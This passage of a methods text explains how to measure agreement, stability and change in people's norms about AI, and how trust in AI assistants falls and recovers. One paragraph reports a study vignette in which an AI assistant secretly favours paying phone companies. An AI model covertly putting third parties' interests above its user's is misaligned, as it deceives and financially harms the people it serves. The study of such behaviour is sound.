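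Agreement also depends on how fine the rating categories are. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people sorted free-form advice from AI models into five verdicts on who was at fault in a dispute. The raters agreed on 66.1% of the advice, with a kappa of 0.57. When the researchers merged the five verdicts into two, narrator at fault or not, agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76. Merging makes sense if the finer distinctions don't matter to the research question, but agreement on the merged verdicts isn't evidence that people agree on the original five.

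Finally, a single rater can change the result. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The new annotator saw stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning annotators. These figures do not establish who was right. The returning annotators may have learned the definition better or grown used to each other's judgement.

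### How 98% agreement can give a kappa of zero

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested AI models on edited versions of dilemmas, so they first had two reviewers check 100 of the edited texts. One question was whether the edit had changed the feature it was meant to change. One reviewer answered yes for all 100 texts and the other for 98, so they agreed on 98%. However, two people who say yes this often would agree just as much by chance:

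Pe = (1.00 × 0.98) + (0.00 × 0.02) = 0.98

κ = (0.98 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 0

Two annotators in the study of everyday dilemmas also agreed on 98% of cases when judging which option was better for the person described. Their kappa was 0.96, because chance agreement was only about 50%. The raw agreement was identical, so the difference in kappa came entirely from how evenly the raters used the two answers.

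Researchers have devised other statistics for lopsided answers, including the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and Gwet's AC1. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) reports PABAK alongside ordinary kappa. For two raters and two possible answers, PABAK is 2Po − 1, which gives 0.96 for the edited texts. The study of mental health stigma used AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. With q at 0.99, chance agreement is about 0.02 and AC1 is 0.98.

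These alternatives can hide a real problem, as another question from the same check shows. The reviewers also looked for unintended changes to the text. One found them in 19 texts and the other in 8, and they agreed on 75 of the 100, which gives a kappa of −0.04. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute their low kappas to lopsided answers, but that doesn't fully explain this result. These figures imply that both reviewers flagged only one of the same texts, and chance alone would have produced one or two. AC1 for the same answers would be a respectable 0.67, because neither reviewer found changes in 74 of the texts.

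A researcher looking for the few unacceptable answers among hundreds from an office assistant would face the same difficulty, because high raw agreement could simply mean that everyone accepts most of the answers. The researcher should therefore count how many answers at least one rater rejected, and how many of those the other raters also rejected.

Rating scales have a similar problem when the scores barely vary. For *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), two of the authors scored 40 cases, many of them deliberately hard, on six moral themes from −2 to +2. Their scores differed by an average of only 0.05 points for proportionality (whether people get what they deserve) and 0.15 points for care and harm, yet the weighted kappa was lower for proportionality, at 0.64 compared with 0.90. This is probably because most proportionality scores were nearly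 the same, which made agreement by chance more likely. The lowest weighted kappa was 0.47, for equality. *KathaTrace* (2026), which evaluates AI-generated picture stories, does not use its 1-to-5 ratings as evidence of reliability, because they cluster too closely for chance-corrected agreement to be stable.

### From one rater to a group average

In their survey of 100 uses of AI, Eriksson and colleagues report an ICC(2,1) of 36.7%, which they take as evidence that people widely share judgements of acceptability. But the other 63.3% of the variance came from differences between raters and from noise, so one person's ratings are a poor guide to another's. The group average can still be useful despite this low agreement between individuals.

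Averaging improves on this. Let the total variance be 1. The part that lies between the uses of AI, 0.367, stays the same however many people rate them. The other 0.633 shrinks as raters who are too high and too low cancel out, and for the average of k raters it becomes 0.633/k. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.367 / (0.367 + 0.633/k). The Spearman-Brown formula expresses the same calculation in terms of the reliability of one rater, R1:

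Rk = (k × R1) / (1 + (k − 1) × R1)

For 10 raters this gives 3.67 / 4.303, or about 0.85. The survey had roughly 70 ratings for each use, as in the last row of the table.

| Raters per use of AI | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.98 |

A reliability of 0.85 means that if a new group of 10 similar people rated each use, their average ratings would correlate with the first group's at about 0.85. Going from 1 rater to 10 raises reliability far more than going from 40 to 70.

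The calculation holds only if raters judge independently. If colleagues discuss the assistant before they fill in the survey, 40 answers may contain little more information than 10. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, such as a reluctance to criticise something their employer has just bought.

The reliability figures also depend on how varied the cases are. The survey's items ranged from everyday courtesy to nuclear weapons, so people could easily tell them apart. The possible replies to Sam's question about Maria are much more alike. If their true averages are spread half as widely, and raters disagree with each other as much as they did in the survey, the variance between cases falls to a quarter of its survey value. The reliability of a single rater then drops from 0.37 to about 0.13, and the office would need 40 raters to reach the 0.85 that the survey reached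 with 10.

The single-rater figure for the YouTube comments was between these. If we treat the alpha of 0.22 as the reliability of one rater, the average rating from the about six people who typically read each comment has a reliability of about 0.63. It would take 20 raters per comment to reach 0.85.

High reliability shows that the averages put the cases in a dependable order, but each average may still be imprecise. The standard error measures this imprecision and equals the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters. If the 40 ratings of the assistant's answer have a standard deviation of 1.8, the standard error is about 0.28. The 95% confidence interval around the average of 3.4 then runs from about 2.8 to just under 4, the neutral point, so the office as a whole might find the answer clearly unacceptable or be almost neutral about it.

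### The same person on another day

Researchers check whether people give the same answer twice by asking them again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the texts harder to recognise.

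The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 overall, and at 0.55 to 0.74 for individual dilemmas. About 49% of ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. Because 54% of participants reversed their view of at least one dilemma, the reversals did not come from just a few erratic people. Another week later, 241 of the participants answered a third time. Their second and third ratings correlated at 0.74, with 43% of ratings changing and 12% crossing the midpoint.

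Dilemmas about life and death are about as reliable as other measures of moral judgement. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite an earlier study of dilemmas that also found 0.66, and figures for moral questionnaires and interviews that range from 0.44 to 0.82. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared dilemmas with two moral questionnaires and found all three about equally stable. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate, though this is only a convention. This level of reliability may be good enough for comparing groups, but not for classifying a person by a single dilemma, since about one in seven would get the opposite label a week later.

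People may have good reasons for changing their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a considered change should last, but the odds of a change in the third round were about three times as high when a participant had already changed the rating between the first two. Only 16.2% of participants reported changing their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and those who reported this and did change a rating accounted for about a sixth of all the changes. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking were weak predictors of who would change. People do not always notice or remember their reasons, so these figures may miss some considered changes, but probably not most of them.

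In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. For each of these, they counted how often a person's answer differed from the one they gave most often. The average ranged from about 6% for easy choices to 20% for hard ones. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had used a similar design with groups of 30 and 82.

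The highest possible score on this measure is 50%, so those percentages are less reassuring than they look. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average between 34% and 38%, depending on how many sessions they attended. On the hardest choices, participants were more than half as inconsistent as someone tossing a coin. The true figure may be higher, because those who stayed may have been more conscientious than the more than 800 other people who passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions.

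Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in people's answers are not just random noise, because people changed more often on choices they found difficult and when they weighed more factors. This argument is weak on its own, since random fluctuations would also tip a close decision more easily than a clear one. As further evidence, they fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions using a formula like Cohen's kappa. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants came to rely on fewer factors. They may have worked out what mattered to them or they may have been tired, and it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

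A check that takes less effort is to repeat a question later in the same office survey. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar pairs of texts were, and saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score for 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the aspect they were rating. The researchers also included pairs of identical texts to catch inattentive raters, and 46 of the 48 ratings for these pairs were the maximum score. The office survey could repeat the vignette about Maria with new names, and add a reply that nobody could reasonably object to as an attention check.

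The researcher has to compare the average ratings from two rounds as well as the correlation between them, because the correlation can be high even when the group's view has changed. If everyone rated the assistant exactly one point lower a year later, the correlation would be 1. The averages can also change because raters have started to use the scale differently.

### Error or real division

Researchers disagree about how to interpret differences between people's ratings. Eriksson and colleagues explain that their model predicts acceptability so well because combining many people's judgements "averages out idiosyncratic individual-level noise". On this view, every use of AI has a level of public acceptability, and individual ratings are imperfect measurements of it. The opposing view is that people who give different ratings often hold different values, so the average may be a position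 nobody holds.

Lo and colleagues looked for such differences in values by dividing their annotators into two groups based on a questionnaire about moral concerns. The 16 people in the smaller group gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than the other 41. Over all the comments, both groups had the same average rating for unacceptability, 2.03 out of 4. But the smaller group was harsher on comments about Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and milder on comments about Lizzo (2.59 against 2.72). With so few people, gaps of this size are only modest evidence of a moral division, but they do show how groups with the same overall average can differ in opposite directions on particular subjects.

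The test-retest results give a rough estimate of how much disagreement is error. The correlation of 0.66 compares people who judged the same dilemma, so about two-thirds of the variance between them was still there a week later. If the same was true of the 100 uses of AI, the 63.3% of the variance that did not lie between the uses would consist of about 42 percentage points of lasting differences between people and 21 points of noise. This estimate combines two studies with different questions and participants, and some lasting differences may only be habits, such as avoiding the ends of a scale. It still suggests that averaging the ratings removes more differences of opinion than error.

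The invented figures below give an example. In each of two offices, 40 people rate the same answer from the assistant.

| Rating | Split office | Indifferent office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (completely unacceptable) | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 (neutral) | 0 | 28 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 (completely acceptable) | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **4.0** |
| **Standard deviation** | **2.6** | **0.6** |

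If the same people answered again a week later and nobody changed their mind, both averages would again be exactly 4.0, so a stable average doesn't show that people agree. The standard deviation distinguishes the two sets of ratings. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorts uses of AI by standard deviation and shows the full distribution of judgements for each.

The indifferent office does not need to change its assistant. In the split office, any single rule will displease about half the staff, and adjusting the assistant until the average rises slightly would not change that. It might be better to let each person decide what the assistant may reveal from their own calendar. If a norm is a shared standard, the split office also has no norm on this question, although smaller groups within it may. For example, the sales team may want to know where everyone is while the engineers want privacy, which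 the researcher can check by comparing the two teams' average ratings.

The meaning of the disagreement also depends on what the survey asked. If the 40 people said whether they personally approved, they can all be right about their own views. If they predicted which answer most of their colleagues would choose, they were all predicting the same thing, so a split means either that many of them are mistaken or that their colleagues have no common view.

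An average is still the right figure for some purposes. A company choosing among 100 possible uses of AI may only need to know which ones will meet the most resistance, and 40 raters per use can be enough to rank them reliably. But a manager deciding whether the assistant may mention Maria's appointment needs to know how many people object, how strongly, and whether Maria is one of them.

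## Showing that a norm has changed

Suppose the office rated the assistant's answer about Maria at 5.0 out of 7 when the assistant was new, and at 3.4 two years later. The office's norm may have become stricter. But the second survey may also have had different respondents or a slightly different question, or the raters may have started giving lower scores for the same opinion. Researchers have to plan for these possibilities before the first survey, because they can't add questions to it afterward.

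### What else can move an average

Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT* reports that in 2023, roughly 70% of teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT found it acceptable to use it to research new topics. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork* gives 54% for 2024, but that percentage covers all teenagers, including those who had not heard of ChatGPT. The share who had heard of it rose from 67% to 79% between the two polls. Acceptance rose from about 47% to 54% among all teenagers, but hardly changed among those who had heard of ChatGPT, from about 70% to 68%. For a norm about ChatGPT, the comparison among those who had heard of it is the most useful, since people who have never heard of it can't have a view.

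Changes to the answer options can also affect results. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) compares three surveys of UK undergraduates about acceptable uses of AI in assessed work. The share who accepted using AI to explain concepts fell from 66% in 2024 to 63% in 2025 and 58% in 2026, while the share who accepted including AI-generated text directly in their work rose from 3% to 6% and then 15%. Stephenson and Armstrong advise caution in comparing the years, because a different organisation ran the first poll and the list of options grew. A student who used to tick "explain concepts" might now tick only "search the internet", which was not an option before 2026. The longer list is less likely to explain the rise for AI-generated text, because it gives people no obvious reason to tick that option more often.

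The researcher should recruit people the same way each time and repeat the question exactly, with the same scale and the same questions before it. The researcher should also include anchor items about things whose acceptability is unlikely to change, such as the assistant announcing that a meeting room is free. If the rating for the answer about Maria falls by 1.6 points and the anchor ratings fall by 0.1, people rating everything more harshly can explain very little of the drop.

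*Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* shows how survey items that stay stable can help confirm that a norm has changed. Its 29,761 respondents answered either in 2019 or in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Hygiene norms became much stronger, while broad cultural measures such as collectivism and traditionalism stayed stable. If people had just become more inclined to give strong answers, the broad measures would probably have changed too.

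To find out whether the assistant caused a shift, the researcher also needs a comparison group, such as a similar office without an assistant. If ratings fall equally in both offices, the norm may well have changed in both, but probably for another reason, perhaps a wider concern about privacy.

Asking the same people again removes differences between samples but misses any shift caused by staff turnover. The best plan is to survey everyone on staff at each wave and separately analyse those who took part in both.

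### When the raters drift

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a repeated human idea as an anchor to check whether an AI system had improved. In the first round, 63 researchers at Duke University each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human idea, taken from a recent paper in the rater's field, on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang, Wang and Chen then tuned the system to these ratings, had it select six ideas for each person again, and ran a second round, typically about three weeks later. The second round included the same human idea, but nobody had told the raters that it would.

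The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the human idea, which had not changed, scored 0.44 points higher. After subtracting each rater's own change on the human idea, Zhang and colleagues found a difference of −0.16 for the AI ideas (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Without the human idea as an anchor, the AI ideas would have appeared to improve. Similarly, an unchanged norm could appear to loosen if raters become more lenient.

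The evidence that these raters drifted is weaker than the study's title suggests. The confidence interval for the 0.44-point gain runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the gain could be due to chance. Individual ratings were unstable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 between the rounds, but ratings can fluctuate without drifting in one direction. The correction is also uncertain, because each rater had only one anchor and any noise in that rating directly affected the result. And if people like an idea better the second time they read it, subtracting the change in the human idea's rating would correct too much, because more than half of the second-round AI ideas were new.

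The researchers' priorities appeared more stable than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much qualities such as originality and clarity counted towards a rater's overall score. The office survey could include a similar check, in which people rate several possible replies to Sam. If staff have become harsher in general, all the ratings should fall, but if they now care more about privacy, the ratings should fall mainly for replies that reveal more.

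### Everyday norms over twenty years

In 2023–2024, Eriksson and colleagues surveyed everyday norms using 120 items that the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues had used in 2000–2003. Each item pairs one of 12 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as laughing out loud in a library. Both surveys covered 26 societies, and the main analysis of change included 22 of them.

Norms had hardly changed overall. Adjusted for age and gender, the average rating was 0.03 points higher on the six-point scale, and people still disapproved of mostly the same things. The table shows the average change for each behaviour across the ten situations.

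| Behaviour | Change in rating (1–6 scale) | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Singing | 0.00 | 41% |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 41% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
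| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that norms became slightly more permissive in general but stricter for behaviours that people consider inconsiderate or vulgar. They had expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable. They give cursing as an example of the stricter norms in their discussion, but the average rating for cursing rose slightly.

The pattern of change was similar across societies (Cronbach's alpha = 0.94). Alpha is high here when items that became more acceptable in one society tended to become more acceptable in the others. With 22 societies, an alpha of 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.42 between the changes in any two of them. The average pattern is therefore reliable, but a single society can differ from it considerably.

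More lenient use of the scale cannot explain these results, because some ratings rose while others fell. Singing, bargaining and talking in effect served as anchors. Norms also seemed to have loosened slightly for behaviours that are inconsiderate only in particular situations, but this result reversed when Eriksson and colleagues excluded careless respondents, meaning those who had failed an attention check.

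Most participants came from convenience samples, so each society's participants may have differed between the two periods in ways other than age and gender. With only two points in time, researchers also cannot tell whether norms changed gradually, changed recently, or went back and forth.

### Fifty years in the United States

Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, compared ratings over a longer period. In 1974, the psychologists Price and Bouffard published college students' ratings of everyday behaviours in 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In January 2023, 555 US adults recruited online rated behaviours in the same situations, including 14 of the original behaviours.

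Most of the 14 behaviours had become less acceptable. Ratings for fighting and arguing fell the most, to averages of 0.71 and 2.21 by 2023. Participants also rated how loud, aggressive and space-consuming each behaviour is, and how pleasant it is for the person doing it. Behaviours that disturb or threaten bystanders more had lost more approval, while pleasantness made no detectable difference. The researchers' explanation is that arguments about harm and unfairness persuade people more easily than other arguments do, so disapproval of harmful behaviour gradually spreads. This result is tentative because it is based on only 14 behaviours.

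The change in the sample is a bigger problem, because the first raters were students and the later ones were a broader mix of adults. To check whether this mattered, Eriksson and colleagues divided the 2023 participants by gender, age, education and politics. The average ratings of opposing groups correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but such correlations can be high even if one group is stricter about every behaviour. If students are half a point more lenient than other adults, replacing them with a broader sample would lower every rating even if no norm had changed. The especially large falls for fighting and arguing are better evidence of a changed norm, because a uniform difference between samples would not produce them. A more direct test would compare the 1974 students only with young, college-educated participants from 2023.

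Alternatively, people may now use both ends of the scale more. This would lower low ratings and raise high ones, so norms could seem stricter for behaviour that people already disliked. This explanation does not fit the results from the 22 societies well. In the 2023 US ratings, talking and laughing are near the top and cursing is near the bottom, so ratings should have risen for talking and laughing and fallen for cursing. The 20-year comparison showed none of these changes.

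Ratings mostly fell in the United States over 50 years but rose very slightly across 22 societies over 20 years. These results are compatible because the two comparisons cover different periods, behaviours and situations. In both, arguing had become less acceptable.

### Faster changes in norms about AI

Norms about AI are newer and may change faster. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share who said that using AI for an academic thesis was cheating fell from 66.7% to 38.9%, then rose to 69.6%. The share who said that professional use was not cheating rose from 57.1% in the first wave to about 70% in the other two.

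Hümmer and colleagues suggest that people became unsure about theses for a while and then returned to stricter standards. However, only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three waves, and some left or joined between them. For theses, 14, 14 and 16 people called it cheating, so the percentage fell in the second wave because 15 more people took part. The result would have been the same if all the original participants had returned with the same opinions and none of the 15 newcomers had considered it cheating. That is an extreme case, but a milder version is plausible, especially since the share of students rose from 43% to 61%.

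The study reports no significance tests. Treating the first two waves as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of about 2 to 53 percentage points. The fall is probably not due to chance alone, but this calculation can't show whether people changed their minds or different people answered. Reporting the answers of people who took part in every wave would help to separate these explanations.

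A much larger study found no such swing. Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026), in *From Novelty to Normalisation*, surveyed staff and students at Ulster University each February from 2024 to 2026. They report 1,665 participants in total, but their yearly figures add up to 2,023, perhaps because some people took part more than once. On a five-point scale, experience with AI text tools rose in all four groups, from 0.39 points among students to 0.87 among non-teaching staff, but no group significantly changed its view on whether using these tools to complete coursework conflicts with the university's integrity policies.

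That question is about official policy, so people may have changed their personal views without changing their answers. A question about restricting students' use of AI comes closer to measuring personal approval. Support for restriction rose by 0.25 points among students, fell by 0.50 among doctoral researchers, and did not change significantly among staff. The paper's discussion section wrongly describes students as less supportive of restriction than before. Greater use of AI evidently does not always make people more willing to allow it.

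The strongest evidence of rapid change therefore comes from the UK survey, where the share of undergraduates who accept including AI-generated text directly in assessed work rose from 6% to 15% within a year. The same company ran both polls, and the rise is well beyond the margin of error of about 3 points. But the students may not have been judging the same thing both times, because AI systems improve quickly and a question with identical wording can refer to very different text a year later.

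### How large a shift a survey can detect

Suppose 40 people rate the assistant's answer in each of two waves, this time on a scale from 0 to 9. If the standard deviation is 2.0, the standard error of each average is 2.0/√40, or about 0.32. With different people in each wave, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.32² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.45

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true shift of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to be too small as too large. To detect the shift 80% of the time, known as 80% power, it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

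(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.45 ≈ 1.3 points

The invented drop from 5.0 to 3.4 on the seven-point scale equals 2.4 points on the 0–9 scale, so the survey would almost certainly detect it. The real shifts over 20 years were much smaller. The next table converts some of them to the 0–9 scale by multiplying by 9/5, and gives the number of raters needed for 80% power if the standard deviation is again 2.0.

| Change over 20 years | Size on a 0–9 scale | Raters needed per wave |
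|---|---|---|
| Crying | +1.0 | about 60 |
| Headphones | +0.9 | about 85 |
| Flirting | −0.6 | about 170 |
| Arguing | −0.6 | about 200 |
| Overall change | +0.05 | over 20,000 |

With 40 raters per wave, the survey would have about a 60% chance of detecting the change for crying and a 27% chance for flirting. Eriksson and colleagues could detect small changes because they had thousands of participants and averaged over many situations. The study of AI and cheating had far less power, with 21 people in one wave and 36 in the next. It would have needed a shift of about 38 percentage points to have an 80% chance of finding a significant change.

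Asking the same 40 people twice makes smaller shifts detectable, because lasting differences between them cancel out. If r is the correlation between their two ratings, the standard error of the difference becomes 0.32 × √(2(1 − r)). With the correlation of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for dilemmas rated about a week apart, the smallest detectable shift falls from 1.3 points to about 0.7. Over two years the correlation would probably be lower. If it were 0.4, the smallest detectable shift would be about 1.0 points.

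Correcting for drift usually makes the estimate less precise. If the anchors are as noisy as the main question and their errors are unrelated to its own, subtracting the change in one anchor raises the smallest detectable shift from 1.3 points to 1.8. Subtracting the average change in four anchors raises it only to 1.4.

### Creating a norm shift in an experiment

A researcher can try to change a norm for some randomly chosen participants, for example by announcing a new rule, instead of waiting years for it to change. In the office example, half the participants might read that the company now forbids telling people why a colleague is away, and everyone would then rate the assistant's answer about Maria. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much beforehand, so a clear difference in their ratings is probably due to the announcement.

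However, a rule from management is not yet a social norm. Participants might call the answer unacceptable because it breaks the rule, even if they see nothing else wrong with it and assume their colleagues don't either. The researcher should ask separately whether participants personally approve of the answer and what they think the norm is. Telling participants later that the company has withdrawn the rule would also help. If their ratings immediately return to the old level, they were probably just applying the rule.

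Researchers can also show participants that their peers now behave differently, for example that 34 of 40 colleagues have started marking medical appointments as private. Across the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation in the survey of everyday norms, Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate people considered them. This may be because people do what they find appropriate, or because they infer that common behaviour is appropriate. An experiment can test the second explanation by giving randomly chosen groups different information about how common a behaviour is.

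Such information may have only a limited effect. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants always rated contributing to a shared fund above benefiting without contributing, however common the researchers made the latter. Participants may also attribute the change in behaviour to something else, such as calendar software that now marks medical appointments as private by default. Telling participants how many colleagues disapprove of the assistant's answer would address the norm more directly. But if the researcher has invented the numbers, some participants may not believe them, and the researcher will have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

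Outside experiments, new rules and changes in peer behaviour often happen at the same time. *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* tracked Americans' perceptions of mask-wearing norms at eleven points, alongside official recommendations and case numbers. Its title attributes the increase to beliefs about how many others wore masks, but all these influences were changing over the same period. An experiment can separate the effect of a rule from that of peer behaviour by using four groups that receive the rule announcement, information about colleagues' behaviour, both or neither.

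Both methods may change people's answers only during the questionnaire. Someone reading alone at a screen also doesn't see how colleagues react, and those reactions help sustain a norm. A more realistic experiment would announce the rule in some offices but not others and survey everyone weeks later. It would need many offices, because with only one in each condition, any other difference between the two, such as a popular manager or a recent leak of personal data, could explain the result.

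## Measuring how trust falls and returns

People in an office may stop accepting their AI assistant's answers but still trust it, so researchers have to measure trust separately, and often enough to see it fall and return. The three main methods are a questionnaire, a single question asked repeatedly, and a record of what people do.

### Questionnaires

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists thirty measures that researchers have applied to automated systems. The table shows the main questionnaires and a newer short form of the first one.

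| Questionnaire | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for Trust between People and Automation | 12 | Trust and distrust, including deception, harm, integrity and dependability |
| Short form of the checklist | 3 | Confidence, reliability and trust |
| Human-Computer Trust questionnaire | 25 | Understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 | Performance and moral qualities; people can skip items that don't fit the system |
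| Trust in Automated Systems Test | 9 | Understanding of the system and its performance |
| Trust in Automation Scale | 19 | Reliability and competence, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions, and trust |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI, shorter version | 14 | How much of the time a robot is, for example, reliable, friendly or responsible |
| Survey based on Mayer and colleagues' model | varies | Ability, benevolence, integrity, general readiness to trust, and trust itself |

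The checklist is the most widely used of these. Some researchers call it the Trust in Automation Scale, which is also the name of the 19-item questionnaire.

The choice of trust measure matters when an assistant does its job correctly but breaks a norm. The Trust in Automated Systems Test covers only understanding and performance, so it could miss much of the damage to trust after the assistant accurately announces Maria's medical appointment. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust or the survey based on Mayer and colleagues' model would suit the office better, because both include moral qualities.

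Long questionnaires interrupt a task, so researchers typically use the 12-item checklist only at the end. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, made the three-item version for repeated use. They chose the items that best predicted people's answers to the rest of the checklist and their intention to use a system, and none of the three concerns integrity.

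Scores on the short form can still fall after some failures of integrity. In one experiment, people read about an AI assistant that recommends phone plans. Trust averaged 5.30 out of 7 when the assistant ranked plans by quality, and 2.92 when it secretly put paying companies first. But the customer in the second story ended up with an unnecessarily expensive plan, so the assistant had also performed badly. In the office, where the answer about Maria is accurate, it would be safer to add a question about integrity and report it separately.

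### One question, asked repeatedly

Many researchers write their own questions to measure trust. According to *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on human-robot interaction, 26.5% of the studies used custom questions and 20.6% used validated scales. Kohn and colleagues found that custom measures are often a single question about how much the person trusts the system.

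A single question takes seconds, so people can answer it after every interaction. Longer questionnaires may miss changes from one moment to the next, according to *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026). Researchers can simplify the question further by asking only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. But a single rating doesn't show why trust fell. Someone who thinks the assistant is incompetent and someone who thinks it is indiscreet may both answer 3. A researcher could therefore ask the single question every day and use a full questionnaire at the start, after the violation and at the end.

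### What people do

People who trust a system tend to follow its advice, delegate more to it and check it less, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. In the office, the researcher could count how often people look at Maria's calendar after the assistant has already told them where she is. This would mainly measure whether they trust the assistant's accuracy. The number of medical appointments that people still enter without marking them as private would be a better measure of whether they trust it with personal information.

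Following advice is evidence of reliance only if the person would otherwise have done something else. Most researchers therefore have people give their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

Behaviour and stated trust sometimes agree closely. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people solve 30 problems each with a simulated AI assistant. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The higher the rating, the more often they switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it on the next problem. Across three versions of the experiment, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.95. They are based on average switching rates at each level of trust, so they overstate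 how well a rating predicts one person's next decision.

Other studies have found large differences between the two, which one research team called the "trust reliance paradox", as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* recounts. There are several reasons for the differences:

- **Confidence in oneself.** People may rely on a system they hardly trust if they trust their own ability even less. Kohn and colleagues describe a questionnaire that asks about both for this reason.
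- **Risk.** In Mayer and colleagues' model, people act on their trust only if it outweighs the risk they see. An employee may let the assistant announce a dentist's appointment but not a visit to a psychiatrist.
- **Lack of choice.** If the company requires everyone to use the shared calendar, using it says little about trust.
- **Social barriers.** In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students considered teaching staff more credible than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person.

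*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people may both rely on a system although only one of them considers it trustworthy. Their behaviour alone would not distinguish them, so researchers also need to ask people whether they trust the system.

### Why more trust is not always better

Trust in a system is useful only to the extent that the system is trustworthy, because too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to research on automation in the 1980s, when some operators accepted clearly wrong advice and others ignored good information.

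In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, 20 doctors diagnosed invented patients. Doctors working alone were right about 74% of the time, and the AI about 71%. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust was not randomly assigned, so doctors who knew less may have both trusted the AI more and found its mistakes harder to spot. In further experiments, however, people were shown reasons why the AI might be wrong only when their trust was above 8, and this reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23%.

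Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that separate good reliance from bad:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

Someone who always obeys the AI accepts 100% of its correct advice and rejects 0% of its wrong advice. A trust rating of 10 out of 10 would not show that this person follows the AI even when it is wrong.

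Both measures require a correct answer, which a question about norms may not have. The researcher could instead ask people to predict what the assistant will say about an entry marked private, and compare their predictions with what it actually says. If the assistant still reads such entries aloud, an apology that restores trust does harm, because people will go back to entering things they want to keep secret.

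### Baseline, violation, repair and follow-up

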